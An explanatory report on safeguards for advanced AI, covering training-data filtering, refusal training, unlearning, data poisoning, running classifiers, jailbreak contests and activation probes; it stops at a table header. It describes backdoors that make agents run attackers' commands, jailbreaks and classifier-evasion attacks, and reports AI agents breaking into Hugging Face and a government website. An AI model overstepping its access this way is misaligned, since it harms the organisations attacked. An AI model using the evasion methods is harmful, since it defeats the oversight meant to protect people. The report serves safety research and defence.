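# Guardrails and safeguard systems for advanced AI: how they work, where they fail, and whether to standardise them

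## What guardrails and safeguards are

Safeguards for artificial intelligence are measures developers use to stop an AI system from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. They include training that makes a model refuse certain requests, filters that screen what people type and what the model returns, checks on who may open an account, and limits on which computers an AI program can reach. Most work on safeguards concerns general-purpose AI, which can write text and code, analyse images and carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Products such as ChatGPT are built on this kind of AI. Knowledge that helps a virologist develop a vaccine can also help someone build a weapon, so a developer cannot remove the danger simply by leaving a feature out.

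Specialists use "safeguard", "guardrail" and "mitigation" loosely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines a safeguard as a protective measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, but its glossary has no entry for "guardrail". Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, reserve "guardrails" for components that control a model's inputs and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models, uses all three words interchangeably in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

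In this report, a "safeguard" is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling serious harm, whether the measure is in the model, around it or in the rules for access. A "guardrail" is a technical safeguard that checks, blocks or changes a system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. For example, a filter on outgoing text is a guardrail, but an identity check at sign-up is only a safeguard. A "safeguard stack" is all the safeguards that apply to one deployment.

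### Model and system

A model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step using many examples. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the model "the trained artefact" and uses "system" for what results when someone integrates that artefact into something larger. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications.

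Safeguards trained into a model's weights go wherever the weights go, though further training can change them. Filters, account checks and logs apply only to the system they are part of, so a second company that builds a customer-service chatbot on the same model may run different filters or none. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for others to run and change, has to supply these surrounding safeguards themselves. Testing the model alone can therefore be misleading about the product, which may be safer because of its filters or more dangerous because of its tools.

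### Harm by a user and harm by the model

Misuse, the more familiar danger, occurs when a person gets an AI system to help them do deliberate harm. Among misuses, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) concentrates on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with sophisticated cyberattacks. The other danger is that the model itself takes a harmful action that nobody authorised. Bengio and colleagues class such cases as malfunctions, and developers often call them misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for example, that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that use tools to pursue a goal, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disclosures of similar incidents followed, including the hacking of an Australian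 government website.

These two dangers call for partly different protection. A misuser has to ask for something, so a refusal, a filter or an account check can act on the request. When a model oversteps on its own, the request may be proper and the harm may lie in how the model carries it out, so filtering the request doesn't help. Protection then has to come from containment (technical limits on what the model can reach) and from monitoring what it does. Some measures protect against both dangers. For example, the same kind of automated monitor can check for a user's attempt to obtain weapons advice and for signs of deception in a model's reasoning.

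### One request through a full stack

Suppose a hospital technician asks a chat assistant how to inactivate samples of a dangerous virus before disposal. The question is legitimate, but it uses much of the same vocabulary as illegitimate ones. Products run different checks in different orders, and the sequence below combines controls that the Frontier Model Forum describes separately.

The account check comes first and doesn't consider the content of the question. It uses facts about the sender, such as the account, the apparent location and sometimes a verified identity, to determine whether this person may use the service and with what permissions. Some developers block users in countries under sanctions, although users can often disguise their location. A vetted researcher might get a version with fewer restrictions, an arrangement known as trusted access. The check then passes on the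 request and its permissions.

An input filter then receives the text, often with the earlier part of the conversation. The filter is usually built around a classifier, a model that scores text for a category of harm. Requests that score below a set threshold go on to the main model. When a request scores above it, the system can block the request, end the session or send the case to a human reviewer. The technician's question might well score high because it names a pathogen, and a strict threshold would then block it even though the technician has a good reason to ask. A safeguard's false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through.

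The main model receives whatever the filter has let through, along with the developer's standing instructions. Its tendency to refuse comes from the same weights that produce its answers, not from a separate check inside the model. It can make mistakes both in answering and in refusing. A model that declines a blunt harmful request may comply when the user rewords it or divides it into steps, while a model trained to be too cautious may refuse to answer ordinary medical questions.

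An output filter then scores the model's answer, because a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful answer. Classifiers trained for the task can work while the model is still writing, so the system can cut an answer off partway. The technician receives the answer if it passes and a refusal or an altered text if it does not.

The last step is to review exchanges after they happen. The company logs each request, the answer and any filter warnings, and analysts or automated tools search these records for patterns that no single exchange would show, such as a dangerous procedure requested in small, innocuous pieces. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, according to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated classifier's confidence is too low. A review can lead to a closed account or, in severe cases, a report to the police, and it can reveal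 weaknesses in the filters for the developer to correct. But it cannot retract an answer already sent, and it requires the company to keep conversations that users may have expected to be private.

An assistant that can run code or change files needs further controls between the model and its tools. A permission system can require human approval before an action, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) can limit the damage an action does.

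### Two ways to sort safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by what they do, and arrives at five functions:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or skill out of the model, chiefly by removing hazardous material from the training data. The gap is not always permanent, because a model can piece together harmless facts and a user can supply the missing material.
- Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it harmfully. Developers show it examples of good refusals, reward answers that people prefer, or have another AI system judge its answers against written principles.
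- Detection and intervention covers automated monitoring together with the response to what it finds. Monitors can read requests, answers, the model's written reasoning or its internal numerical states.
- Access control governs who can use a model and which capabilities they get, and also what the model itself can touch. Identity checks, gradual rollouts and sandboxes all fall under it.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help others to defend themselves. A developer might share information about threats, or support the screening of orders at companies that synthesise DNA.

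Some of these measures are better established than others. In its July 2025 brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum listed refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs as measures named in every member's safety framework, and data filtering and staged release as measures named in some. It classed targeted unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, and verification of users' real identities partly as experimental techniques.

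In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three classes. System safeguards keep an attacker who already has access from obtaining harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep the attacker out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The classes are part of a five-step process for evaluating protection against misuse, and they do not cover security against theft of the model.

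Each scheme makes something clear that the other obscures. The British one puts upkeep in its own class, whereas the Frontier Model Forum treats continuing checks mainly as part of assessing whether safeguards work. The Forum's list includes containing a model that acts without authority, but the British definitions assume a hostile person, so a sandbox around a model in training doesn't fit any of them well. The schemes also use the word "system" differently. The Forum separately sorts measures by level, and calls one "system-level" only if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A trained refusal changes the parameters, so it doesn't qualify, but it is a system safeguard under the British definition. Two developers could therefore both report strong "system" safeguards and mean different things.

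### Safeguards across the lifecycle

There is no agreed list of the stages in a model's life either. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* acknowledges that international frameworks don't share one, and uses five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. Bengio and colleagues list six stages, from data collection to monitoring and updates after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses three: research, use inside the company and release to others.

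The table's eight stages separate internal use and modification by outsiders from release because different people hold the model at those points and different safeguards apply. The third column uses the Forum's functions. The fourth applies the AI Security Institute's definitions to each measure, though the institute does not classify the measures itself.

| Stage | Safeguards at this stage | Function | British class |
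|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Removal of hazardous material from training data | Capability limitation | System |
| Training | Refusal training; feedback from people or AI systems; targeted unlearning; sandboxes | Behavioural alignment; capability limitation; access control | System; no clear class for sandboxes |
| Testing | Isolated test environments; trial attacks on single safeguards and on the whole stack | Access control for the environments; the attacks provide evidence about other safeguards | No clear class for the environments; the attacks provide evidence |
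| Internal use | Monitoring of models at work; limits on tools and files; human approval of risky actions | Detection and intervention; access control | System, if the threat is an employee; otherwise no clear class |
| Release | Account checks; staged rollout; input and output filters; human review | Access control; detection and intervention | Access; system |
| Modification by others | Screening of customers and of the data they use for further training; filters that a product builder adds | Access control; detection and intervention | Access; system |
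| Upkeep | Searches of logs; repeat tests against new attacks; updated filters; warnings to other organisations | Detection and intervention; supporting ecosystem | Maintenance |
| Withdrawal | No specific measure in either scheme | None | None |

The balance of safeguards in a stack changes as a model moves through the stages in the table. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. The last row is empty because neither scheme covers the end of a system's life. This is a gap, since the British government's code treats that phase as one that needs securing.

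### From moderation filters to layered systems

Online platforms were already using classifiers to find abusive comments when language model developers applied the same idea to prompts and answers. Any software team could install such screening from 2023, when Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit for setting rules on what a chatbot may discuss and do, and Meta released Llama Guard, an open model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. By mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum could cite a fourth Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma family and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose training data follow written rules about permitted and restricted content. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Twelve companies published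 or updated frameworks that year describing how they would manage such risks. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 then drew attention to unreleased models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and it considers training without live internet access the responsible course for its most advanced models.

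## Safeguards trained into the model

A language model's parameters are set in two main phases. In pretraining, a training program adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to turn the model into an assistant. Developers can build safeguards into the parameters by removing dangerous material from the pretraining text, using post-training to teach the model to decline certain requests, or erasing particular knowledge from the finished model through unlearning.

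### Filtering the training data

Pretraining sets contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read, and running a good classifier over every one takes a lot of computing. Developers can reduce the computing by running a simple filter first and using the classifier only on the documents it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind, built to remove biology text that could bear on weapons. A program first searches each document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, and the pipeline discards those that score above a set threshold. Because the classifier processes only a small part of the text, it used less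 than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The classifier is meant to keep useful text that a keyword list would discard, since the list can't distinguish a paper on vaccine design from one on making a virus more dangerous. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* left out the classifier and discarded everything the list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final part, which uses more specialised and instructive text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

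O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. They measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, which covers related biology but not the ability to make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original set, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on general benchmarks covering common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology.

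O'Brien and colleagues also tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. They don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, noting that the benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

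These were small models with no chat training, and the effect may be weaker in other models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove weapons-related text, which cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to the score from random guessing. This filtering also preserved useful abilities, but a reduction of a third leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in place.

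Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that both document and token filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents because a short hazardous passage can sit inside an otherwise useful text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the neighbouring subject, but they detected no loss in other fields. The trend is encouraging, though the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

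Labelling mistakes either remove harmless documents from the training data or leave hazardous ones in. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* filter at 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. A looser filter would keep more good science but miss more hazardous documents. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so even a small amount of missed material may teach them something dangerous.

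A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use hazardous material it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. They could still read and reason about facts they had not learned, so a search tool can restore what the filter removed. The researchers add that someone who can find the right document by searching has less need of the model. They also suggest that a developer hosting its own model could make use of this weakness by leaving dual-use knowledge out of the parameters and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it.

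The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that filtering training data works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is probably because, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be abusive or willing to help with a crime. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because they had seen too little of it to recognise it.

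Outsiders can rarely tell what a developer has filtered. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o when it trained an open-weight model, and quotes Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, calling AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. According to O'Brien and colleagues, no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. "Data filtering" can also mean different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information among the material removed, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training. This offers less protection than the kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

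### Training the model to refuse

A pretrained model does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses 4,500 refusals to harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary instructions in its experiments. This is far less data than the hundreds of billions of tokens used in pretraining.

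In reinforcement learning, which comes next, people rate the model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Training then shifts the main model's parameters towards answers that the second model scores highly. The result can only be as good as the ratings, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe as sometimes inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed. Developers can have an AI system do some of the rating. They can also train the model to reason through a written policy before it answers, in the hope that it will handle requests unlike any in its training examples. However, the model can still misapply the policy, and the policy may be vague where a request is ambiguous. In adversarial training, staff or automated tools attack the model, and the developer trains it to refuse the attacks that worked.

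Developers can do safety training alongside the rest of post-training or separately. Beam's developers trained one copy of the pretrained model for capability and another for safety, then trained the final model to learn from both.

All these techniques change how the model tends to respond but leave its knowledge mostly intact. Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath and that further training can quickly revive. Anyone able to modify the parameters can therefore remove the refusals with fairly little further training. People without that access can still find jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced exercise that produced over 60,000 successful prompt injections, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July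 2025 show attack success rates falling slightly, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

Leaving a model's knowledge intact means a doctor or a security engineer can still use it, but it also leads to some false refusals. It is also hard to predict how training on one subject will affect a model's behaviour on others. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code, using only code examples.

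Filtering training data can also affect how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. They suggest that refusal here requires only telling familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, a developer could not easily permit questions on one part of the removed field and refuse them on the rest, because the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

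### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text, one representing the knowledge to remove and the other the knowledge to keep. In a common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), extra training pushes the model's internal numerical states towards a random pattern when it processes the first collection, and keeps them close to their original values when it processes the second. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the states for harmful text away from their original direction. Developers can use either method without repeating pretraining, so they can respond to a hazard discovered only after the model was finished.

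Some methods reduce a model's useful abilities more than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking had only minor effects on general benchmark scores. They left another technique out of their comparison partly because it had damaged fluency and unrelated abilities in earlier tests.

Durability is the main problem. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Shilov and colleagues compared methods on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the model's original performance in biology took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, an unlearning method. It took 85 million when biology articles had been filtered out of the training data, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental science had been filtered out too. Rathi and Radford found that this gap between filtering and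 unlearning widens as models grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as a promising way to make open-weight models harder to tamper with.

Unlearned knowledge can even return by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection wore off quickly, while the filtered models kept theirs. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard.

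Unlike filtering, however, circuit breaking made models bad at answering hazardous biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, presumably because it disrupts how a model handles the subject as well as what it remembers. Models with both protections withstood several kinds of attack better than models with either one alone. No combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

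Shilov and colleagues propose reserving a small set of parameters for the hazardous subject before training begins, so that the developer can remove it later. Text labelled as hazardous may change only those parameters, and the model learns everything else with them switched off part of the time. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates labelling errors because hazardous documents that the classifier missed still tend to change mainly the reserved parameters, so much of what the model learned from them disappears as well. In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the removed biology took 92 million tokens, as many as under the stricter filter. Training on general knowledge was 6% less efficient. This is a good result at very small scale, but nobody has yet shown that it carries over to a commercial model.

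### Poisoned training data

Training can also introduce dangerous behaviour that the developer did not intend. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training set to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make large models harder to poison, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is an impractical amount of text to plant.

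For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

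The planted behaviour was simply to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. The figure of 250 makes poisoning more plausible, but it cannot be generalised to all models or all kinds of corruption.

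Later work has dealt with part of this uncertainty. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text to plant a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. The backdoor survived clean supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the agent carried out the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts when the model had 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other type, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

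A tenth of a percent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the earlier result's 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes at a poisoning rate equivalent to about 500,000 tokens, but it remains unclear whether a small fixed number of documents can reliably plant a complex behaviour in a very large model.

Post-training data are also vulnerable, including the examples meant to teach refusal. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, corrupting 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of them, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Without the trigger, the rate stayed near zero. Adding clean data does not reliably fix this. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), bad behaviour under the trigger was most frequent when poisoned examples made up an intermediate share of the fine-tuning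 set, so diluting them could make the problem worse. This is consistent with the weakening that Souly and colleagues observed, because their clean data came after the poisoned data instead of being mixed in with it. Some of the evidence in *Homeopathic Learning* comes from single training runs, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why flaws at this stage are costly

A developer can replace an external filter without changing the model, but a flaw learned in pretraining carries over to any model built on the same parameters. Both of Beam's specialised copies began from one pretrained model, so each could draw on anything harmful it had learned. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after supervised training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The later stages had taught the agent to use its tools without correcting what it had learned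 earlier. The surest repair is to clean the data and pretrain again, which is slow and expensive. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

Ordinary testing may not reveal a backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models with a backdoor averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean version. On test prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that a safety test can also miss the problem if it uses only one kind of prompt. An outside evaluator usually sees a model's answers but not its training data, and would have to guess the trigger, which could be almost any text.

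## Filters and classifiers around a running model

Developers can sometimes repair a filter outside the model within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the policy for a biology filter, generated new training data and retrained the filter's classifier in that time. Such a classifier is usually a smaller language model than the one it guards.

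### From written policy to classifier

The developer first has to decide what the classifier should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a written policy, which they call a constitution, that lists both restricted and permitted content. On chemical weapons, for example, it restricts help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. They found the list of permitted content essential for keeping false refusals down.

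The next step is to turn the policy into labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Automated tools then translated and paraphrased these examples, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind had cybersecurity experts do part of this work. The experts chose and labelled short attack requests and "hard negatives", which are legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened.

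Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. This is fairly simple for a filter on requests, because the whole text is available. A filter on answers has to judge text that the model is still writing. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, after each token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't reverse that decision later, so during training the researchers gradually moved from scoring each position separately to using the highest score reached so far. Larger classifiers and larger training sets generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false flags, so better filtering tends to require more computing.

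### Thresholds and actions

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more legitimate ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from a public collection of chats. Kramár and colleagues instead gave each kind of mistake a weight. A false flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false flag on a hard negative, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Different weights would have produced a stricter or more lenient filter from the same scores.

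Developers set some thresholds to catch even requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. With the larger margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The system also needs a rule for what to do with a flagged request. It can block the request, log it for review, or pass it to a stronger check or a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a product that combines several of these options. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 answers instead and the user sees a notice. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, neither model answers. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger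 them.

Redirecting a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false flag less of a problem, since the user still gets an answer. Redirection protects against misuse only as long as the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. False flags can also cost users money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears.

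Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 initially had a hidden safeguard against certain requests about building advanced language models. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, its developer said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false flags. The company nevertheless made the safeguard visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

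### Separate filters for requests and answers

An input filter can block a request before the model starts answering, but its prediction of what the answer would contain has to be based on the request. An output filter can check the answer itself, but the user may have seen part of the answer before the filter acts. Sharma and colleagues used one of each. In a sample of attack prompts from their tests, about 14% of attacks succeeded when the model's trained refusals were the only defence. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

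They had collected those prompts in a contest with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Nobody found a single method that drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

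For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This system blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 4.4% of attempts succeeded, meaning they got past both the classifiers and the model's own refusals. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

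A public demonstration in February 2025 tested the classifiers against people who could adapt their methods. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. As Anthropic pointed out, the conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have updated the classifiers and investigated users who kept setting them off. Still, the result shows that a 95% success rate against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a filter will resist people who keep trying.

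### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing at Anthropic exposed a problem with judging requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack, reconstruction and output obfuscation, whose harmful content is hard to recognise in the request or the answer alone. Such attacks also make the model's answers worse. On very difficult science questions, one attack cut accuracy from 74% to 32% and another to 49%. The loss varied enough between attacks that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

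An exchange classifier reads the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes it. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this design, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against separate filters. The rate fell by about half, although this estimate is rough because testers found only two vulnerabilities in the new design. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the separate filters because a larger classifier had to read every answer.

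### Base rates and cascades

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter will be wrong most of the time when it flags something. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 95% of these will flag 95. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, that adds about 10,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful.

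A second, more expensive check can run on just those 10,095 requests. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the false flags, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the remaining flags are correct, and there are few enough for people to review. The second check has run on only about a thousandth of the traffic, but the service misses about five more harmful requests. A real second check might do worse than this, because it runs only on requests the first check flagged, rightly or wrongly, and classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

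Developers call this arrangement a cascade. They usually make the first check much more sensitive than in the example, because a flag at that stage only sends the request to the next check and doesn't inconvenience the user. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small classifier read everything and sent about 10% of traffic to one roughly three times its size. They say OpenAI also uses two tiers, starting with a fast classifier that only determines whether the content relates to biology.

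If the first check is more sensitive, the second has to be far more precise than the one in the example. When the first check passes on 10% of 10 million requests, the second receives a million, and wrongly flagging 1% of those would bring the number of false flags back to about 10,000.

The cascade used less than a fifth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and was about as robust in testing. The two-stage design accounted for only part of this saving, since a newer and more efficient second classifier would have cut compute to a third by itself.

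### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states, or activations, instead of its text. A language model computes thousands of activations for every token it processes. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

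Probes need careful training because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, so it can still score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not get an entire answer flagged.

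According to Anthropic, probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal states. The company also found that probes and text classifiers detect different things. Cunningham and colleagues have evidence of this difference from recorded attacks. A probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the text classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone.

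Google DeepMind's results are less favourable to the first claim. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that screen requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with the same model prompted to act as a classifier. Both the probe they selected and the prompted model missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble attacks), compared with 14.1% for the prompted model. On publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and the prompted model 8.7%. But when another AI model had disguised the harmful request, the probe missed 42.5% and the prompted model 20.7%. The tests covered only requests, and only in cybersecurity, where attack and defence look much alike, so they don't establish how well probes work on answers or in other domains.

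Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts requests with a low probe score, flags those with a high score and sends those in between to a language model. Consulting the language model on about 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini.

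### The 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues combined all these ideas in their final design. A linear probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The final score for those exchanges gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. The team compared the design with its three predecessors:

| System | Computing, relative to separate filters | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
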